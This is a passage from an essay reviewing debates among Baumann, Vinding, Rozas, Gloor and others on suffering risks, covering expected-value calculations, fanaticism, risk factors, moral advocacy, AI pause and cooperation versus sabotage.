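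People who study digital minds are probably more inclined than other experts to think them possible, and because there is no agreed test for sentience, nobody can check such forecasts against a track record. The figures also aren't estimates of suffering, since an experience need not be unpleasant, but they do make Baumann's assumption look moderate. If we take the 65% at face value, and the chance that digital minds would suffer on an astronomical scale once they exist is about 1 in 650, the probability of an s-risk from this route alone is one in a thousand. No one has good evidence for such a number, but it takes some confidence to insist on a much lower one.

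### What the multiplication yields

According to Rozas, Baumann assigns s-risks a probability of at least 0.001. Vinding, drawing on Bostrom's figures, writes that the suffering possible beyond Earth is more than ten million times all the suffering that could exist on Earth in the future. Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000.

The expected suffering from s-risks would be ten thousand times that of Earth's entire future, even if Earth's future were certain to be as bad as possible.

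The calculation treats every s-risk as if it caused the maximum possible suffering in space, though most would presumably cause far less. If the average s-risk reached only a ten-thousandth of the maximum, it would still be a thousand times worse than the worst future on Earth, but the expected value would fall from 10,000 to 1. The calculation also assumes that a thousand times as many victims is a thousand times as bad, an assumption Baumann and Vinding both accept.

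A more serious problem is that the product measures how much suffering there might be, while the choice of priority depends on how much of it we can prevent. Baumann explains that a vast number of individuals will shape a large future, so our influence will be diluted. If the future is ten million times larger and our share of influence over it is ten million times smaller, the two factors cancel and only the low probability remains. The table compares work on s-risks with equally skilled work on Earth's own future.

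| How much our influence over s-risks is diluted | Expected suffering prevented, relative to work on Earth's future |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10,000 times as much |
| 1,000-fold | 10 times as much |
| 10,000-fold | The same |
| 10 million-fold, in proportion to the size of the future | One thousandth as much |

Baumann thinks the dilution is only partial. In a large future, almost everyone would live after us, and we can influence them but they cannot influence us. He compares the present generation to a population bottleneck, a small group from which a whole interstellar civilization would descend. This is a good reason to think we have more than an average share of influence, but it does not establish how much more. Depending on that one quantity, the results in the table range from an overwhelming case for prioritizing s-risks to an overwhelming case against it. Being early also helps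 only if the effects last, and most of what people did a thousand years ago with the distant future in mind has left no trace we could identify.

Baumann notes that the argument for dilution applies only when later individuals make their own decisions. A permanent dictatorship, or a single AI system in control of everything, would leave them little to decide. If such an outcome is possible within our lifetimes, people who act beforehand could have enormous influence over what follows. The dilution argument is therefore weakest against s-risks in which somebody soon gains lasting control.

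According to Rozas, Baumann also replies that early efforts in a neglected field are especially likely to be effective. This supports prioritizing s-risks over well-funded causes more than over other neglected ones, and Baumann grants that work for wild animals and invertebrates is also highly neglected.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Rozas accuses Baumann of overlooking the problem of fanaticism. Ranking actions by expected value alone can make any risk with a nonzero probability, even one in a trillion trillion, our top priority if the outcome would be bad enough. Rozas says that Baumann endorses this implication, which most people find very hard to accept.

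In the Center's own version of the problem, a stranger promises to repay Pascal an infinite sum tomorrow if he hands over a hundred dollars today. As long as there is some chance that the stranger is honest, the expected gain seems to justify paying. The Center's *Non-Negligible* considers rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, as Vinding also suggests, but concedes that any cutoff feels arbitrary. It then argues that s-risks are likely enough to exceed a sensible cutoff because they could come about in many ways, the mechanisms are familiar from history, and technology and population may both keep growing.

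Taking an s-risk seriously at Baumann's minimum probability of 0.001 doesn't seem to require fanaticism. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the effective altruist Gregory Lewis observes that we routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. Such an s-risk would be a thousand times more likely than that.

The probability that one person's work will make the difference is much smaller, though. Suppose a thousand people could together reduce a risk of 0.001 by a tenth over their careers. On average, each would lower it by one in ten million, which is below Lewis's line. We usually judge joint efforts by what the whole group can achieve, as with voting in a large election, and by that standard the work remains respectable. But if the whole group could lower the risk by only one part in a trillion, the argument would fail even if s-risks were "non-negligible".

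Two years before his book appeared, Baumann wrote that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning, and he listed an aversion to fanatical conclusions among the reasons for caution. Rozas's charge is therefore fairer as a criticism of the book than of Baumann's whole position. Rozas also admits that expected value theory has no good alternative yet, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism focus on less severe but more likely risks.

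The Center recommends giving s-risks "proportional moral weight" but doesn't specify what the weight should be proportional to. If it is expected suffering, the figure of 10,000 would again outweigh nearly everything else. If it is something else, the Center has yet to explain how to measure it.

### Does most future suffering lie in a few scenarios?

Focusing on worst-case outcomes would be much less appealing if ordinary bad futures accounted for most expected suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann tries to make the question precise by imagining all possible futures ranked by how much suffering they contain, then asking what share of the expected total comes from the worst 1%. He suggests that extreme outcomes "dominate" if that share exceeds 50%, or if the worst 5% account for more than 80%.

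War casualties and damage from natural disasters are concentrated in this way. But police forces do not spend their whole budget on murder, and it isn't clear that factory farming causes more suffering today than fishing, insect farming and the incidental harm people do to animals. Baumann concludes that common sense supports only a moderate emphasis on worst cases. He thinks the special reasons to expect future suffering to be more concentrated are rather weak, partly because he doubts that futures differ in expected suffering by more than about six orders of magnitude.

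Baumann's own model suggests that a range of six orders of magnitude would be enough for the worst futures to dominate expected suffering. He proposes that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what values they hold. Suffering then has a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The worst 1% of futures contain a share of expected suffering equal to Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is about 9% when σ is 1 and 37% when σ is 2. If the middle 99% of futures span six orders of magnitude, σ is about 2.7, so the worst 1% contain roughly 64% of expected suffering and the worst 5% contain about 85%. This would meet both of Baumann's conditions for dominance. We can only guess whether futures vary that much, but his doubts about the range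 weaken the case for focusing on worst cases less than he supposes.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding argues that even if future suffering has a fat-tailed distribution, we shouldn't necessarily work only on a few nightmare scenarios. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In 2007 the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth, but that group included more than three million people, who had made their money in many different ways. Word use is even more concentrated. In one large collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. A program aimed at 135 sources of suffering would be narrow relative to all possible sources, but it would cover far more than a few.

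Vinding adds that some efforts, such as building a movement of people who care about suffering, may reduce many risks at once. We also don't know which risks are the worst. He likens choosing one to drawing from a hundred tickets in the hope of getting the longest, with mostly speculative information about their lengths. Baumann agrees that one can believe extreme outcomes dominate and still prefer measures that work across many of them, and he credits Vinding with this point in a footnote. Vinding himself says the argument does not prove that broad work is better. If one risk were both large and unusually easy to prevent, a narrow effort against it could do more good.

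Baumann ultimately endorses moderate versions of all three premises, rejects the strong ones, and would divide resources between worst cases and other outcomes. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, which invited applications for the fellowship that began in February 2026, he tells prospective fellows that they may reasonably conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to come first. He considers further work on s-risks valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. That view makes sense only if he expects dilution or some other obstacle to remove most of the factor of 10,000.

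## How to reduce s-risks, and where other effective altruists disagree

Nobody knows which s-risk, if any, will come about, so Baumann looks for risk factors, conditions that would make many s-risks more likely or more severe. Doctors use risk factors in a similar way. Many people with high blood pressure never have a heart attack, but lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, and nobody has to predict which one a patient would have had.

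### Baumann's risk factors

Baumann described four risk factors for s-risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. One is advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space, because humanity could hardly cause astronomical suffering without it. He doesn't conclude that space colonization is bad in itself, since it also has large potential benefits.

Another risk factor is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. People might not see the danger, might not care about it, or might fear that a rival will overtake them if they stop to take precautions. We usually deal with problems as they arise, which would not work for an s-risk that nobody can stop once the suffering has begun.

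A third factor is weak security against people or AI systems that want to cause harm. Baumann suspects that strong defenses may contribute even more to s-risks than strong offensive weapons, which military analysts commonly worry will tempt countries to strike first. If nobody can invade a regime's territory, nobody can deter it from what it does there, and the distances between galaxies might make every power's territory impossible to invade.

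The last factor is polarization between groups whose values have little in common. Such groups find it harder to compromise, even on measures against suffering that require little sacrifice, and their conflicts are more likely to escalate.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that works well in some respects can make up for failures in others. If few people care about suffering but the political system takes everyone's concerns into account, those few may still obtain protections that demand little of others. Doctors learned about blood pressure by following thousands of patients, but nobody has observed an s-risk, so Baumann's list relies on general reasoning about how societies fail. Arms races and lawlessness are worth preventing anyway.

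In *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann gives a chapter each to moral advocacy, better politics, emerging technologies and long-term impact. Moral advocacy is meant to counter indifference. Better political institutions could reduce polarization and enforce basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others or threatening to do so. He thinks such rules might prevent the worst outcomes even if most people have poor values.

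Care with emerging technologies mainly means care with AI. Developers might give an AI system a "surrogate goal", an additional, harmless goal, so that anyone trying to extort the system would threaten that goal instead of sentient beings. *S-risks*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, also mentions research on how AI systems interact, since systems that seem safe individually can produce terrible results together.

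Because so much is uncertain, most current work builds the capacity to act later, by doing research and finding more people who care about s-risks. 80,000 Hours advises such people to understand the field well before trying to achieve anything substantive.

### Moral circle expansion and concern for suffering

Moral circle expansion (efforts to get people to consider the interests of more beings) could help reduce indifference. Vinding counts it among the more promising things to support, but he thinks it could backfire. Many people believe that the lives of wild animals are good on balance, and some even defend factory farming because the animals would otherwise not exist. If people with such views came to care more about animals, they might want to bring more of them into existence, which would also create more suffering. Vinding discusses this problem in a separate essay in the Center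 for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

Baumann adds that more compassion might increase agential s-risks, for example through extortion, because a threat to torture simulated minds works only on someone who cares about them. He also notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where enormous numbers of animals suffer.

Rozas doubts that moral circle expansion would backfire. The record of animal advocates supports this doubt, since they have mostly tried to get animals out of farms, not to breed more of them. But today's advocates are a small and unusual group, and Vinding worries about what a much larger and more optimistic public would do.

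He would rather promote concern for suffering itself, which he expects to help in almost any future. Vinding borrows an argument from Brian Tomasik. Someone who campaigns against climate change may later learn that a warmer world contains less wild animal suffering, and that the campaign therefore did harm. People who aim to reduce suffering can change what they work on when the evidence changes. Vinding adds that this strategy appeals to people with opposite expectations. David Pearce thinks biotechnology could abolish suffering altogether, while Tomasik thinks humanity will probably increase it vastly, and both want people to care more about suffering.

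Much of this work would not require anyone to adopt new values. In a 1996 American poll, 67% agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering is just as important as a person's. Minimizing suffering was the most popular aim in the Future of Life Institute survey, with support from about a third of respondents. Few people act on these values, and Vinding thinks the greatest potential may lie in helping them do so. This is also why he warns advocates not to antagonize anyone. His reading of the polls may be too hopeful. It is easy to agree with a pollster, and a large gap between what people say and do may mean that they never held the belief very firmly.

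### Is moral advocacy zero-sum?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Against moral advocacy* (2013) that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. As Baumann summarizes the argument in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, other groups will respond by spreading opposing values, and the efforts will cancel out, wasting resources that everyone could have used for something they all wanted.

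Vinding responds that this treats values as abstract systems competing for resources, when cooperation takes place between people. He adds that most people value open discussion and benefit from hearing the best case for views they don't hold. He quotes John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion does most harm to those who reject it, because they lose the chance to correct an error if the opinion is right, and the clearer understanding that comes from answering it if it is wrong. Vinding concludes that people who keep their own opinions quiet for the sake of cooperation are themselves being uncooperative. He also notes that Christiano defines his own preferences by what he would judge good upon reflection, and that hearing other people's arguments is one of the best ways to find that out.

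Baumann concedes more to Christiano. He accepts that the part of advocacy that merely promotes a view, rather than helping people reflect, may be a problem for cooperation. But he adds that even this part is rarely zero-sum, because nobody wants to minimize total welfare and so altruistic values are almost never exact opposites.

Mill's argument applies well to a book of philosophy that sets out objections and tries to answer them. It applies less well to some of Vinding's other suggestions, such as documentaries, compassion training and a focus on elites, who have disproportionate influence. Vinding defends compassion training by arguing that most cultures already regard compassion as a virtue. This reasonably defends compassion in general, but someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering might still object to a campaign that trained only people's feelings about suffering.

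### Should we shape values or technologies?

Vinding favors increasing concern for suffering over trying to influence particular technologies. Influencing technologies may seem more direct, since most future suffering would probably involve ones that nobody has invented yet. But he gives the example of factory farming, which depended on big farms, big trucks, big slaughterhouses and much else. He doubts that working on any one of these would have been the best way to prevent the suffering. Getting people to act on their professed concern for animals would have affected the whole industry. Even if a single technology turned out to be decisive, he would try to increase concern for suffering among the people developing it, who know far more about it than outsiders do.

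In 2017 Baumann was "fairly agnostic" about the choice. He thought that work on technology would do more good if someone could find a tractable and reliably beneficial measure, partly because a few specialists can influence a technology, while advocacy needs many people. But such a measure is hard to find, and work based on a wrong forecast may be wasted. He suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape technology, much as Vinding did.

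Vinding and 80,000 Hours differ mainly over how likely one technology is to matter far more than the rest. Vinding expects future AI systems to be numerous and varied, with no single system in charge. 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts risks from advanced AI first and estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If AI is that important, a few people working on it could affect most of the future, which would make it much less like a factory farm than Vinding supposes.

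Vinding has since offered another argument for working on values. Technology may eventually reach limits set by physics, whoever develops it. He estimates that computing power could reach its limits within about 250 years at current growth rates. How people use that technology would still depend on their values and institutions, so he sees more reason to improve those than to speed up invention. Baumann makes the related point that s-risks depend mostly on what happens once every possible technology exists, whereas extinction risk depends heavily on the order of inventions. Neither point counts against building safeguards into early AI systems, since those systems might determine whose values last.

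### Preventing extinction or preventing the worst

The best reason to expect a good future is that people will try to create one, whereas an extremely bad future would require things to go wrong in quite specific ways. For this reason, Lukas Gloor, who writes from a suffering-focused perspective, accepts that the best futures are much more likely than the worst.

There are also reasons to doubt that the future will be good. 80,000 Hours notes that flourishing may require many things, such as happiness, justice and beauty, while suffering seems bad on almost any view. Vinding's *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* uses historical examples to question the belief that humanity is steadily becoming wiser and more moral. These points are stronger evidence for a mediocre future than for a terrible one.

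80,000 Hours considers outcomes worse than extinction much less likely than extinction. In its 2022 profile of s-risks, it rates work on them as "sometimes recommended" and estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide do it. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", below core problems including loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power.

A terrible future could be the more important risk despite its lower probability. Suppose that extinction is 100 times as likely as a terrible future. Let a good future have value 1, extinction 0, and a terrible future −*w*, where *w* is the weight someone gives to the terrible future's suffering relative to the good future's happiness. Replacing extinction with the good future gains 1, and replacing the terrible future with the good one gains 1 + *w*. If we could reduce both risks by the same fraction,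 they would compare as follows.

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Extinction : terrible future | Which is more important to prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 : 2 | Extinction, by a factor of 50 |
| 10 | 100 : 11 | Extinction, by a factor of about 9 |
| 100 | 100 : 101 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 100 : 1,001 | The terrible future, by a factor of about 10 |

Gloor himself roughly estimates that someone must weigh extreme suffering about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as heavily as extreme happiness before preventing harm becomes the priority for the long-term future. He thinks classical utilitarians are right, given their values, to be optimistic. The table also assumes that creating happy beings is valuable. For anyone who accepts the Asymmetry, the future happiness lost through extinction matters little, so preventing a terrible future could take priority at a much lower weight on suffering.

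Gloor then considers how people who prioritize preventing harm should view extinction. He estimates at least an 80% chance that a pandemic or nuclear war that destroyed civilization would only delay space colonization, because survivors would rebuild, possibly with worse values and politics. Preventing such disasters would therefore make the future more stable but also make colonization about 10 to 20% more likely. He tentatively concludes that this work is unlikely to help by the standards of people who prioritize preventing harm. AI is different, because a system that wiped out humanity might colonize space itself. Gloor therefore thinks aligning AI with human aims is probably valuable to both sides, if developers guard against the worst failures.

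Other longtermists have also begun to worry less about extinction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift toward risks such as extreme concentration of power. In reply, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event before 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of our civilization.

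This brings MacAskill closer to Baumann and Vinding, who also care more about what the future contains than about whether there is one. But MacAskill considers missing out on a wonderful future a great loss, and most of his 50% may not involve astronomical suffering. Hutchinson remains unsure about the shift because extinction is permanent, while the effects of most other actions fade within centuries.

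### Does human control of AI lower the risk?

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding rejects an assumption behind much of the debate about pausing AI development, that the future will be good if humans stay in control and bad if they don't. He argues that humans have a poor moral record and that competition could lead to terrible outcomes whether humans or AI systems are in charge. Tomasik puts the probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI at 52%.

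Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause and thinks someone could reasonably support one. But he doubts that any realistic pause would be clearly beneficial, and he expects more from safety measures aimed specifically at worst cases and from persuading people to take s-risks seriously. He may undervalue the time a pause would provide. Hutchinson observes that a pause would let the world prepare for all sorts of risks from AI, and the measures Vinding prefers also need time. A pause could therefore be useful even if Tomasik's estimate were exactly 50%, as long as people used the time well and the pause did not make competition worse.

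Other civilizations are an even larger source of uncertainty. In an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding argues that humanity's possible impact on s-risks is "double-tailed" because, at the extremes, we might either spread suffering through space or prevent an alien civilization from doing so. Keeping humanity on Earth would rule out both. Vinding tentatively concludes that, for a wide range of impartial values, it is safest to focus on improving the quality of our future.

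Gloor gives the second possibility much less weight because the observable universe appears to be empty, and because humanity would have to be both powerful and reliably compassionate to prevent suffering elsewhere. He thinks people who want to minimize suffering have more to lose than to gain from space colonization. If he is right, Vinding's argument is only a weak reason to welcome expansion.

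### Cooperation instead of obstruction

Gloor, Baumann and Vinding all reject sabotaging space programs or efforts to prevent extinction, though someone who agrees with Gloor might be tempted to do so. Conflict between groups with different values is one of Baumann's risk factors, so sabotage could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Baumann accepts that refusing to cooperate can be rational in a single encounter, but these groups will deal with each other repeatedly, and each can reward or punish what the others did before.

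Cooperation also gives suffering-focused altruists a realistic way to get what they want. Gloor imagines a future that is wonderful except for a minority who suffer because of a particular problem. Almost everyone would want that problem solved, but very few would agree to give up the whole future to avoid it. Baumann expects that even slight concern for suffering could prevent much of it if society looks for fair compromises. Similarly, welfare laws and stunning before slaughter prevent some of the worst suffering on farms, although most people care little about the animals.

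Those laws are also an example of how little a compromise may achieve, since Baumann still calls factory farming horrific. But a movement with fewer than 50 specialists could not stop humanity from expanding into space. It gives up very little by ruling out any attempt to do so, and it keeps the goodwill it would need to win safeguards from people who want to expand.
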